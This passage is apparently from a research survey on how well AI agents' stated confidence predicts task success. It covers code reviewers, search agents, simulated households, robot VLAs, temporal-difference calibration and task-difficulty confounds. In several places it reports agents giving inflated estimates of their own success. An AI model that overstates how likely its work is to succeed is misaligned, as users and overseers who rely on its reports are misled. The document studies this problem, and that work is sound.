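| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini's stated confidence of 77% in its finished work is 55 points too high. But the size and even the direction of the error depend on when the model is asked. Claude was underconfident by 10 points when asked 75% of the way through its steps and overconfident by 34 points when asked after the work was finished, although its success rate was the same in both cases.

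The drop in confidence during a run was a poor predictor of failure. Average confidence differed by no more than about five points between runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. A user who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

Pre-task estimates separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished change. The AUROC was 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini, but with only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the early estimate was 45% because the agent didn't know the exact name of a browser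 setting. After seeing a tidy attempt, the reviewer gave 82%, but the attempt failed.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also asked models for their confidence before they attempted each task, using 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. The experiment excluded models whose reasoning could not be turned off, because they could solve a task before giving their estimate.

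Li and colleagues found a very different effect of timing in text-only search agents. Halfway through an episode, no confidence signal they tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, but the agents' final stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. Calibration also improved but remained poor. Average confidence fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end, while the agents succeeded in about 31% of those episodes.

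The type of task can't fully explain the disagreement, since Li and colleagues also found AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 at the end of text-only command-line tasks. Their agents rated their own work and had seen the output of every command they ran. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment hadn't worked on the change they were judging and couldn't run it. Confidence ratings given after the work is finished can therefore be based on very different amounts of evidence.

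### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs improved calibration in all three models. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Lowering every estimate usually improves calibration in agents that are far too confident, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether confidence fell more for failures than for successes.

With the new prompt, GPT's confidence fell by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, and its AUROC didn't improve. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to success rate, worked better than the prompt. It gave an ECE of 0.01, although random variation across 100 new tasks would usually produce a higher ECE even with perfect calibration. If a prompt only lowers every estimate, recalibration can have the same effect without a longer review.

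For the other two models, the new prompt may have made stated confidence better at distinguishing successes from failures. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. These differences could still be due to chance.

Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the original question was badly worded, because the reviewers who looked for bugs also did more work, averaging 23.4 steps compared with 12.7 in the ordinary review. In one case, the ordinary reviewer saw that the change added a new field to a list and gave it an 85% chance. The prompt to look for bugs led the other reviewer to also read the function that produces the output. It found that the function left the field out, and gave 25%.

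Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own changes than for Gemini's, but Gemini's estimates were also higher for GPT's changes, by 19 points. Both models were overconfident about each other's work as well as their own, so favouritism can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

### Search results and code execution

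The tools an agent uses can also change its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* tested a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with no tools, with a tool it could use when prompted, and after reinforcement learning had trained it to use that tool. The tool was a search engine for two sets of factual questions and a Python interpreter for three sets of math problems.

The paper measures the model's average confidence in wrong answers, using only questions that it got wrong in all three settings. Search raised that confidence and code execution lowered it. The paper attributes this to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something, and the model may take relevant-looking text as support for its answer, whereas faulty code often produces an error message.

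An agent filing an expense claim could get both kinds of feedback from its screenshots. A receipt with a plausible total is like a search result, because if the agent has opened the wrong receipt, nothing on it shows the mistake. A red warning beside an empty field is more like the error message from a failed program.

Confidence in wrong answers does not measure calibration, however, because it ignores how often the model is right. If the model is about equally confident in its right answers, subtracting its accuracy from this confidence gives a rough estimate of its overall overconfidence. The table gives both quantities.

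| Questions and tool | Confidence in wrong answers: no tool / prompted / trained | Rough overconfidence in points: no tool / prompted / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% / 90% / 95% | 72 / 56 / 52 |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% / 91% / 97% | 67 / 69 / 69 |
| AIME 2024, code | 97% / 92% / 87% | 85 / 87 / 69 |
| AIME 2025, code | 97% / 90% / 88% | 81 / 85 / 68 |
| MATH-500, code | 97% / 91% / 89% | 34 / 43 / 12 |

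For the trained search agent, these estimates are close to the published ECEs of 0.528 on Natural Questions and 0.699 on HotpotQA. They suggest a more mixed conclusion than the paper's. On Natural Questions, search made the model more confident in its wrong answers but probably reduced its overall overconfidence, because accuracy rose from 15.5% to 43.1%. Prompting the model to use code probably increased its overall overconfidence, because it then solved fewer problems. Only training with the code tool reduced both confidence in wrong answers and overall overconfidence.

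The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, since the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. A better test would give the same model the same questions with search, with code and with neither. It should include larger models too, because the comparison of tools used only one model, which has three billion parameters.

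The upgrade to Liang and colleagues' video-search agent worsened calibration with Gemini but improved it with Qwen. A tool's effect on confidence may therefore depend on the model as much as on the kind of feedback.

### Keeping the question and training the model

Training the model while keeping the question the same can also test whether the wording causes the problem. Hathidara did this with a text-only agent in a simulated household. Training that rewarded accurate forecasts of the final outcome cut the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. It also raised the AUROC for the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward. A control agent, rewarded only for giving its confidence in the right format, improved by 0.02, which could be due to chance.

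*The Confidence Dichotomy* reports similar gains from training text-only search agents. On Natural Questions, training with its preferred reward raised the small model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70, cut its ECE from 0.53 to 0.30 and slightly improved its accuracy.

So the original question could produce better answers, and its wording was not the only obstacle. But the results don't show what the models learned. Training may have taught them to recognise likely failures, or to report signs of failure they already detected but had left out of their stated confidence.

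Training can also improve calibration while making a model less accurate. One reward in *The Confidence Dichotomy* gave a point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error in confidence. A correct answer with 0% confidence so earned 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer at the same confidence. With this reward, the small model's ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.09, but its accuracy dropped from 43.1% to 22.3%.

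### Separating wording, information and ability

A clearer experiment would record episodes without asking about confidence. Researchers could then stop each recording at the same points, make copies, and ask a different question in each copy. All copies of an episode would share the same outcome, so the question couldn't affect how well the agent did the task.

To test wording, researchers would change only the question and give every copy of the model the same evidence and number of steps. A request to look for bugs would then no longer allow twice as much investigation. If a new wording changed average confidence but not AUROC, recalibration could have the same effect. If it raised AUROC, the original question had failed to elicit something the model could tell from the evidence.

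A test of how information affects stated confidence would keep the question fixed and vary what the model sees, such as the instruction alone, the latest screenshot, the whole record, or the record without its search results. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) uses a similar test on vision-language models, hiding a model's own reasoning but not its answer and measuring how much the stated confidence changes. If hiding the reasoning doesn't change the confidence, a longer record may not help the model assess itself either.

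This test is especially useful in Minecraft, because the game's internal data can provide an accurate text description of the scene. If confidence predicts failure much better with that description than with the image, at least part of the agent's difficulty is in seeing the scene. If confidence predicts failure equally well with either, the problem is more likely to be in judging the plan.

To test a model's ability to predict failures, researchers would give the same recordings and questions to other models, including a copy of the original trained to predict outcomes on other tasks. If another model predicts failures well, the recordings contained enough evidence and the original model didn't use it. If only the trained copy succeeds, none of the tested prompts could replace training, although another prompt might.

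The experiment would need more tasks than most studies have used. An 80% chance of detecting an AUROC difference as large as Claude's (0.55 versus 0.64) would require roughly 400 tasks, assuming a similar success rate and a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates. Recording that many desktop episodes would cost about $29,000 at the *OSWorld 2.0* rate of roughly $72 per task. The extra questions would add much less if they cost about as much as Kaddour and colleagues' reviews, which averaged $0.23 for the ordinary version and $0.52 for the bug search.

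## Confidence in a step and confidence in the whole task

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should predict the success of its current step or of the whole task. When the agent copies the employee number at step 139 of the expense claim, for example, they could ask for its confidence in that step or in the whole claim.

A supervisor can use low confidence in a particular step to decide where to look, and before an irreversible action, such as sending an email, the user mainly wants to know whether that action is right. Researchers also have far more outcomes to test against when they study single steps. But someone delegating the claim needs a confidence estimate for the whole task, which also avoids having to define a correct step.

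The choice between step confidence and whole-task confidence matters because users generally can't work out the whole task's probability of success from the confidence in individual steps, even when every step confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Two kinds of calibration

Step-level calibration applies the earlier definition to single steps, so 90% of the steps in which the agent states 90% confidence should succeed. For whole-task calibration, let *Y* be the label of the whole episode and *R<sub>t</sub>* the probability of final success that the agent states at step *t*. The agent has whole-task calibration if

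Pr(*Y* = 1 | *R<sub>t</sub>* = *r*) = *r*

for every level *r*. Lin and colleagues require this to hold at each step *t* separately, counting only the episodes that last until that step.

Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. For example, an agent might have to complete two steps that both succeed if the same coin toss lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, but the chance of completing the task is 0.5. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, a confidence of 0.5 in each is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the agent can never complete the task.

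For two steps with success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the chance that both succeed is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* √( *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) )

where *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. It is 1 in the first version of the coin example and −1 in the second. Step confidences contain no information about *ρ*.

Longer tasks leave even more room for error. If an agent succeeds at each of 20 steps 95% of the time, its chance of getting all 20 right could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if all the mistakes fall in the same 5% of episodes, and 0 if each step fails in a different 5%, so that every episode contains exactly one mistake.

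### Multiplying, averaging and taking the lowest

Researchers still need a rule for combining step confidences into one number. Xiong and colleagues multiply them, Yu and colleagues average them, and a third option is to take the lowest. The table applies each rule to two invented episodes of 20 steps.

| Step confidences | Product | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
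| Nineteen steps at 0.99, one at 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the steps' chances of success is right if the steps succeed or fail independently and no mistake can be repaired. The second assumption often fails, because agents can notice and correct a wrong entry. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of steps but repairs half of those mistakes without further consequences, 2.5% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of success over 20 steps rises from 0.36 to 0.975<sup>20</sup>, or 0.60.

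The average is the chance that a step picked at random will succeed, which can differ from the chance of completing the task. The two are equal if all the steps succeed or fail together. In the second episode, the average doesn't show that one step will probably fail. The lowest confidence shows this, but it leaves out the risk that builds up over many fairly safe steps.

The exact version of the product rule multiplies the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. When both steps need the same coin flip to land heads, the second is certain to succeed once the first has, so the calculation is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But an agent stating its confidence in a step may not know whether its earlier steps were right. For example, it would need to know that it misread the receipt at step 102 to give the right figure at step 139.

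Counting a step as correct whenever the task can still succeed afterwards can also help. A repairable mistake is then no longer a failure, and an episode succeeds exactly when all its steps are correct. However, an observer usually can't tell whether the task can still succeed, and estimating this is as hard as the original problem.

Early mistakes often cause later ones, so steps tend to succeed or fail together. When they do, multiplying the steps' true success rates underestimates the chance of completing the whole task. This dependence therefore can't explain a product of stated confidences that is much too high, and the obvious explanation is overconfidence in the steps. An agent that states 0.95 for steps it gets right 85% of the time is only 10 points too confident in each. Over four independent steps, the product of its stated confidences is 0.81 and its true chance of success is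 0.52, a gap of 29 points.

Lin and colleagues found this effect in a text-only model that answered chains of four unrelated questions. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product of the confidences over a chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in single answers had about ten times the effect of the correlation (0.468 against 0.048). A rule fitted to the outcomes of other chains removed most of the calibration error, even though it did not account for correlation.

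### Errors that cancel over time

Asking the agent about the whole task requires no combining rule. Lin and colleagues propose testing the answers with trajectory-checkpoint ECE. This method records the agent's stated chance of final success at several checkpoints in each episode, labels each estimate with the episode's final outcome, and computes ECE over all the estimates together.

This pooling can hide serious errors. For example, an agent might succeed in all 50 of its short episodes and 20 of its 50 long ones, for 70 successes in 100 episodes. It states a confidence of 0.6 at the start of every episode, and again late in the long ones.

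| Checkpoint | Episodes | Successes | Success rate | Stated confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Late | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Pooled | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The pooled error is zero, but the agent is underconfident by 0.1 at the start of a run and overconfident by 0.2 late in it. Recalibrating on the pooled data would change nothing, since the agent's confidence of 0.6 already matches the pooled success rate. Late in a long run, an operator would see a confidence of 0.6 when the true chance of success was 0.4.

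Pooling also gives long episodes more weight, because they contain more checkpoints. If the agent reports its confidence at every step, a 40-step episode counts ten times as much as a 4-step one. Lin and colleagues therefore also compute a version in which every episode has the same total weight.

They recommend reporting the error for each step number, including the largest. But few episodes reach the late steps, so the largest error can easily exceed the pooled error by chance. In a simulation of a perfectly calibrated agent with the same number of checkpoints as their first experiment, the largest error was typically 2.2 times the pooled error and sometimes five times. Estimating the signed gap takes fewer episodes.

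### Confidence during short searches

That first experiment used a text-only agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024. The agent answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. It had up to six steps per question, and at each step it could look up an article or give its final answer. It also stated how confident it was in the current action and how likely its final answer was to be right. The 300 episodes produced 954 checkpoints, and 65.7% of them ended in a correct answer.

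The table compares five estimates of final success. "Steps so far" is a simple statistical model whose only input is the current step number. In the last row, the model also takes the episode's final length as input.

| Estimate of final success | Pooled ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in the final answer | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
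| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Steps so far | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Steps so far and final length | 0.097 | 0.204 | 0.645 |

The stated confidence had a Brier score no better than 0.250, which an agent would get by always stating 0.5. The product of step confidences ranked the episodes better than the step number did. But after Lin and colleagues corrected for making twelve comparisons, no difference between stated confidence and the step number was statistically significant on any of the three measures.

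Recalibration corrected the average error over the whole experiment, giving an ECE of 0.028, but left the gaps at late steps almost unchanged. The signed gap of the original confidence had risen steadily from −0.17 at step 1 to +0.32 at step 6. Recalibration therefore did little to help an operator decide whether to stop a search that has already taken five steps.

The last row shows how an episode's final length can leak its outcome. Of the 201 episodes that took exactly three steps, 77% succeeded, compared with 13% of the 15 that reached the six-step limit. Many of those 15 never gave an answer. A model given the final length can therefore predict that a six-step episode will probably fail, but the final length isn't known while the agent is working.

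The same leak affects charts that show confidence at a given percentage of an episode, because calculating the percentage requires the final length. This can reverse a result. The agent was underconfident at the start when steps were grouped by number, but appeared overconfident in the first quarter when they were grouped by percentage. The first step of a three-step episode is already a third of the way through, so the first quarter includes only episodes of four steps or more, which failed more often.

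The problem persisted when Lin and colleagues gave the same 300 questions to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in August 2026, again as a text-only agent. It answered 71.7% correctly, but its pooled ECE was 0.248, twice that of the older model. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.25 in the early steps and 0.61 in the late ones, although the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Its stated confidence ranked the episodes significantly better than the step number did, but the step number was useless here because nearly all the searches were short.

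### Fifty steps in a simulated household

Three steps are too few to show much about long tasks. Lin and colleagues tested agents in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, with a limit of 50 steps per episode. An agent based on Qwen3.5-9B completed 51% of 512 episodes, and one based on Llama-3.1-8B completed 32% of 416. A planner built into the simulator can calculate how many steps remain to the goal, so the researchers could label a step as wrong if it increased that number.

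| Estimate of final success | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: Brier | Qwen: AUROC | Llama: ECE | Llama: Brier | Llama: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in the task | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 | < 0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| Steps so far | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

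Stated confidence did worse than the step number on every measure, for both models. Successful episodes end early and failed ones usually run to the limit, so a high step number predicts failure. The product of step confidences falls with every step, so it partly tracks the step number, which may be why it ranks the episodes better than the agent's direct answer does. Determining how much of any score comes from elapsed time rather than foresight is a separate problem.

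An episode's final length leaks even more about its outcome here. Using it along with the step number cut Qwen's Brier score from 0.168 to almost zero, because an episode that used all 50 steps had nearly always failed.

Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is far below chance, partly because its confidence rose as its chance of success fell. In the first ten steps it was overconfident by 0.30, which implies an average confidence of roughly 0.6. In the last ten it was overconfident by 0.83, so its average confidence was at least 0.83. Recalibration then removed virtually all the calibration error by turning the forecast into an almost constant 11%, the success rate over all checkpoints, like that of the constant forecaster discussed earlier.

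The two kinds of confidence also had opposite errors in the same episodes:

| Signed gap | Qwen: early | Qwen: late | Llama: early | Llama: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the current step | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Confidence in the whole task | −0.12 | +0.42 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Late in an episode, both agents' confidence in their next step was too low, and their confidence in completing the task was far too high. A researcher who tested only the step confidences would have concluded that the agents were underconfident.

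The product rule also underestimated how often Qwen would avoid mistakes over many steps. Even the true success rates of its first 20 steps multiply to 0.49, but the agent got through 20 steps without a mistake 62% of the time. Its mistakes were concentrated in certain episodes, as they would be if one mistake led to another.

The agents often recovered from a wrong step but still failed the task. On average, Qwen made its first wrong step about a third of the way through an episode, and Llama a fifth. Both were more than 84% confident in that step. In about six in ten of these episodes, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. Yet only 10% of Qwen's episodes with a wrong step succeeded, and 8% of Llama's. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the steps the agents used to undo their mistakes.

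An episode could also fail without any wrong step. The published rates imply that about 68 of Qwen's 512 episodes failed this way, presumably because the agent ran out of steps without getting closer to the goal. In such an episode, an agent could be right about every step and still wrong about the task. A stricter label, which required every step to make progress, would have marked many steps in these episodes as wrong. Under that label, the measured link between wrong steps was also about ten times stronger for Qwen.

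### Learning the rule from finished episodes

If no fixed rule is reliable, researchers can fit one to past outcomes. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) do this for text-based agents in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, takes the probabilities that the language model assigned to its output tokens at each step and summarises them in 48 numbers. Some describe the first and last steps, and others how much the probabilities vary within a step or change between steps. A logistic regression then turns the 48 numbers into one probability of success.

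On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the method had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for stated confidence. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, it cut the ECE from 0.66 to 0.03 but raised the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of that drop in ECE probably came from lowering all the estimates towards the model's low success rate.

The fitted rule sometimes worked on new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues fitted it to simple factual questions, it did slightly better on HotpotQA than a rule fitted to HotpotQA itself. But a rule fitted to multiple-choice questions had an ECE of 0.50 on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The method also needs the complete record of an episode, so it can help a user decide whether to accept a finished answer but can't be used to predict failure while the agent is working.

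### A robot's confidence in its next movement

Many VLAs, which control robots, choose each movement by assigning probabilities to possible action tokens. These probabilities describe only the next movement, but researchers can test them as if they were forecasts of whether the whole task will succeed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* does this by averaging the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Its experiments cover four VLAs in LIBERO, a simulator also used in several tests of failure detectors, with 500 episodes for each set of tasks.

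Confidence in a single step may predict success at the whole task because a robot in a familiar situation tends to be sure of its next movement and also tends to succeed. In the main tests, the researchers recorded confidence before the robot moved, because the earliest warning is the safest. They could improve calibration by averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still followed the original. This cut the ECE of OpenVLA, one of the four models, by up to about 40%.

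In all six combinations of three task sets and two versions of OpenVLA, the model's calibration improved sharply until about halfway through an episode, then levelled off or got worse again. Average confidence also differed most between successful and failed episodes at around the halfway point.

The late decline makes sense because the number describes the next movement. After a robot has knocked over a bottle it was supposed to put on a rack, its confidence in its next arm movement may still be high, even though the task has already failed.

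Averaging the confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score throughout the episode but generally made ECE worse. Failed episodes ended with lower averages than successful ones, so the average was useful for ranking episodes. But all the averages were close together, and even the lowest were far too high, since the group of episodes with the lowest confidence near the end almost never succeeded.

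However, the halfway point is known only after the episode ends. In LIBERO, an episode ends when the robot succeeds, while a failed one continues until time runs out, so a failed episode usually takes longer to reach its halfway point. Some of the apparent improvement may come from comparing failures at a later time, when more has gone wrong. The researchers present the halfway result as a diagnosis and suggest that a robot in use would have to estimate its progress another way.

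### Learning from the next forecast

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, argue that action probabilities can't predict success unless researchers relate them to the outcomes of whole episodes. Suppose the people who demonstrated a task opened and closed the robot's gripper at random while its arm moved through empty space. A robot that learned from them perfectly would give each gripper action a probability of about 0.5, although neither action affects the task. This low confidence wouldn't help predict whether the robot would fail.

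They therefore train a small neural network to read the history of an episode and predict its outcome. The usual way to train such a network is to compare every forecast in an episode with the final result. If the episode fails, training pushes all its forecasts towards 0, including those made before anything went wrong.

Temporal-difference calibration pushes each forecast towards the next one instead, and only the last forecast towards the outcome. If an episode has *T* steps, training reduces

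Σ<sub>*t*<*T*</sub> ( *f*(*H<sub>t</sub>*) − *f*<sup>−</sup>(*H*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) )² + ( *f*(*H<sub>T</sub>*) − *Y* )²

Here *H<sub>t</sub>* is the history up to step *t*, *f* is the network, and *f*<sup>−</sup> is a slightly older copy of it. The copy stays fixed for a while so that the network's training target doesn't change with every update.

This works because the chance of success now equals the average chance of success one step later. Say a robot is reaching for a cup. Half the time it gets a firm grip and succeeds in 90% of those episodes, and half the time it gets a loose grip and succeeds in 30%. Its chance of success before the grip is therefore 0.6. If it gets a firm grip but fails later, the usual method moves the earlier forecast towards 0. The temporal-difference method moves it towards 0.9, which reflects many other episodes with a firm grip. The targets average 0.6 under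 both methods, but 0.9 and 0.3 vary less than 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.09 instead of 0.24. However, if the 0.9 is wrong, the error carries over to the earlier forecasts.

In reinforcement learning, a "value function" predicts the reward an agent can still expect. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that when the reward is simply success or failure, the value function is the forecast with the best possible Brier score at every step. This let them use a well-tested training method from reinforcement learning.

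They tested it with two kinds of input: the VLA's action probabilities and the internal state that *SAFE* uses. The table gives Brier scores on tasks left out of the network's training, averaged over 21 splits of the tasks. WidowX and Franka are real robot arms.

| Model and robot | Action probabilities: averaged | Action probabilities: usual training | Action probabilities: temporal-difference | Internal state: usual training | Internal state: temporal-difference |
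|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.356 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.544 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, LIBERO | 0.238 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, Franka | 0.361 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.288 | 0.215 |
| π<sub>0</sub>, LIBERO | – | – | – | 0.172 | 0.097 |

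Averaged action probabilities scored worse in four of the five tests than a constant forecast of 0.5, which would score 0.250. Temporal-difference training improved on the usual training in ten of the eleven comparisons. The real Franka arm was again the hardest test, and even the best score there, 0.215, is only slightly better than 0.250.

Failure prediction improved less consistently. To keep an episode's final length from leaking its outcome, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared all episodes of a task at the length of the shortest one. With action probabilities as input, temporal-difference training raised the AUROC in all five tests, for example from 0.54 to 0.70 for UniVLA. With the internal state as input, it raised the AUROC in three tests and lowered it in the other three. A better Brier score therefore didn't guarantee a better AUROC, although the two tended to improve together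 across all the methods tested.

The trained network also depends on the robot. When the researchers trained it on OpenVLA in LIBERO and then used it on the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413. An operator with a new robot would have to collect new episodes with known outcomes.

A whole-task forecast can also help a robot choose its next step. In one experiment, OpenVLA proposed ten possible movements at a time, a simulator computed the result of each, and the robot made the movement with the highest forecast of final success. On three unseen tasks, it succeeded in 55% of episodes with temporal-difference forecasts and 50% with forecasts from the usual training, both higher than OpenVLA alone. Outside a simulator, the robot would first need a good model of what its movements will do.

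## Foresight, task difficulty and elapsed time

An agent can have a high AUROC because it detects when an attempt is going wrong, because its confidence is lower on harder tasks, or because failed attempts last longer and its confidence falls over time. Researchers disagree about which of these explains the high values in published results.

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, completing the first nine times and the second only once. It always states 0.9 for the first task and 0.1 for the second, so its ECE is 0. The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has higher confidence in 81 of them and ties in 18, for an AUROC of 0.90. But within each task, all ten attempts have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The agent's confidence distinguishes the easy task from the hard one but doesn't distinguish successful from failed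 attempts at the same task.

The table adds two more invented agents with the same outcomes. One reports a confidence of 1 for every success and 0 for every failure. The other is also more confident in its successes than in its failures on the same task (0.2 against 0.1 on the easy task, 0.9 against 0.8 on the hard one), but it is far too confident about the hard task.

| Agent | AUROC, both tasks together | AUROC within each task |
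|---|---|---|
| Knows only which task is hard | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Knows every attempt's outcome | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Knows which attempts fail, but misjudges the tasks | 0.19 | 1.00 |

### What each kind of knowledge is good for

Knowing which tasks are hard helps a user decide what to delegate to the agent, what to give to a person, and where to spend a limited budget. For a user with a mixed queue of tasks, the AUROC over all tasks is a sensible measure. But knowing that a task is hard helps little in deciding whether to restart an attempt, because a new attempt at the hard task would again have a 10% chance of success.

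Restarting makes sense if the agent can tell that this particular attempt is failing. If the agent succeeds at a task half the time, a user who keeps trying until it works will run two full attempts on average. An alarm that stopped every failing attempt halfway through would reduce that average to the equivalent of 1.5 full attempts.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses by replaying recorded attempts by text-only coding agents at 500 tasks. With a limit of two million tokens, one agent solved an average of 53 tasks when it took them in turn and 167 when it started with those that another model had solved most often relative to their token use. The ranking used each task's average token use from the full recordings, so a real user would probably gain less.

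Adding an alarm that could stop a second agent's attempt after five turns didn't increase the number of tasks it solved. Simulated alarms helped only when their within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million, while the real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. An alarm that calls a person might not need to be as accurate, because a false alarm wouldn't stop an attempt that would have succeeded.

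### Why pooled scores hide foresight

Pooled AUROC, which compares attempts at all tasks together, is a weighted average:

AUROC<sub>pooled</sub> = *w* × AUROC<sub>same task</sub> + (1 − *w*) × AUROC<sub>different tasks</sub>

Here *w* is the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. It is 18% in the example, but would be 0.07% with 250 easy and 250 hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost exactly this share for a text-only agent that attempted 500 coding tasks ten times each. At this share, raising the same-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would add less than 0.001 to the pooled score if the AUROC for the other pairs stayed the same.

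With one attempt per task, *w* is zero. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a study of text-only reasoning, points out that differences in task difficulty could then explain any pooled AUROC, however high.

Pooled AUROC can be much higher than within-task AUROC. In 80,036 recordings of text-only coding agents, a predictor that used only failure rates from other attempts at the same task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that read the first five turns had a pooled AUROC of 0.686 and a within-task AUROC of 0.543. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a similar gap for one measure of token certainty in text-only question answering, with an AUROC of 0.801 across questions and 0.583 within them.

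Pooling results from several agents can also make a predictor seem better at judging task difficulty than it is. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that treated every task as equally difficult still had an AUROC of 0.715, because some agents succeed more often than others.

The Minecraft results are open to the same doubt. If an agent succeeded as often as GPT-4V did with plain prompts in Yu and colleagues' additional experiment, and based its confidence only on whether each task was easy, medium or hard, its AUROC would be about 0.80. GPT-4V's best AUROC in the main experiment was 0.83. The main experiment had a lower step limit, so its success rates may have differed, but GPT-4V could have achieved most of its score by recognising hard tasks.

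### Four versions of AUROC

Hathidara uses four versions of AUROC to separate these explanations. Each version compares steps from successful attempts with steps from failed ones.

| Measure | Steps compared | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any steps | Task difficulty, elapsed time, foresight |
| Between-task | Any steps, using the task's average confidence for each | Mainly task difficulty |
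| Within-task | Steps from attempts at the same task | Elapsed time, foresight |
| Within-task, same step | Steps with the same number, from attempts at the same task | Foresight |

For the last measure, let *a<sub>s,t</sub>* be the AUROC among attempts at task *s* that reach step *t*. The score is the average

(1/|*C*|) Σ<sub>(*s*,*t*)∈*C*</sub> *a<sub>s,t</sub>*

where *C* contains every combination of task and step with at least one success and one failure. The ordinary within-task score averages one AUROC per task in the same way. Tasks that always succeed or always fail don't count towards either score.

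An example shows why the step number matters. A successful attempt lasts two steps, and a failed attempt at the same task lasts four. In both, the agent states a confidence of 0.9 at the first step and lowers it by 0.1 at each later step. The within-task AUROC is 0.75 because the failed attempt has more late steps. When only steps with the same number are compared, the attempts tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

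A high between-task score doesn't rule out foresight. An agent that knew every outcome in the two-task example would have an average confidence of 0.9 on the easy task and 0.1 on the hard one. Its between-task AUROC would therefore be 0.90, the same as for the agent that knew only which task was hard.

Hathidara also tests a baseline that uses only the step number and ranks earlier steps higher. Like the step-count model of Lin and colleagues, it can score very well over a whole episode. But it scores about 0.5 in the early window (the first three steps), because nearly every attempt reaches the third step.

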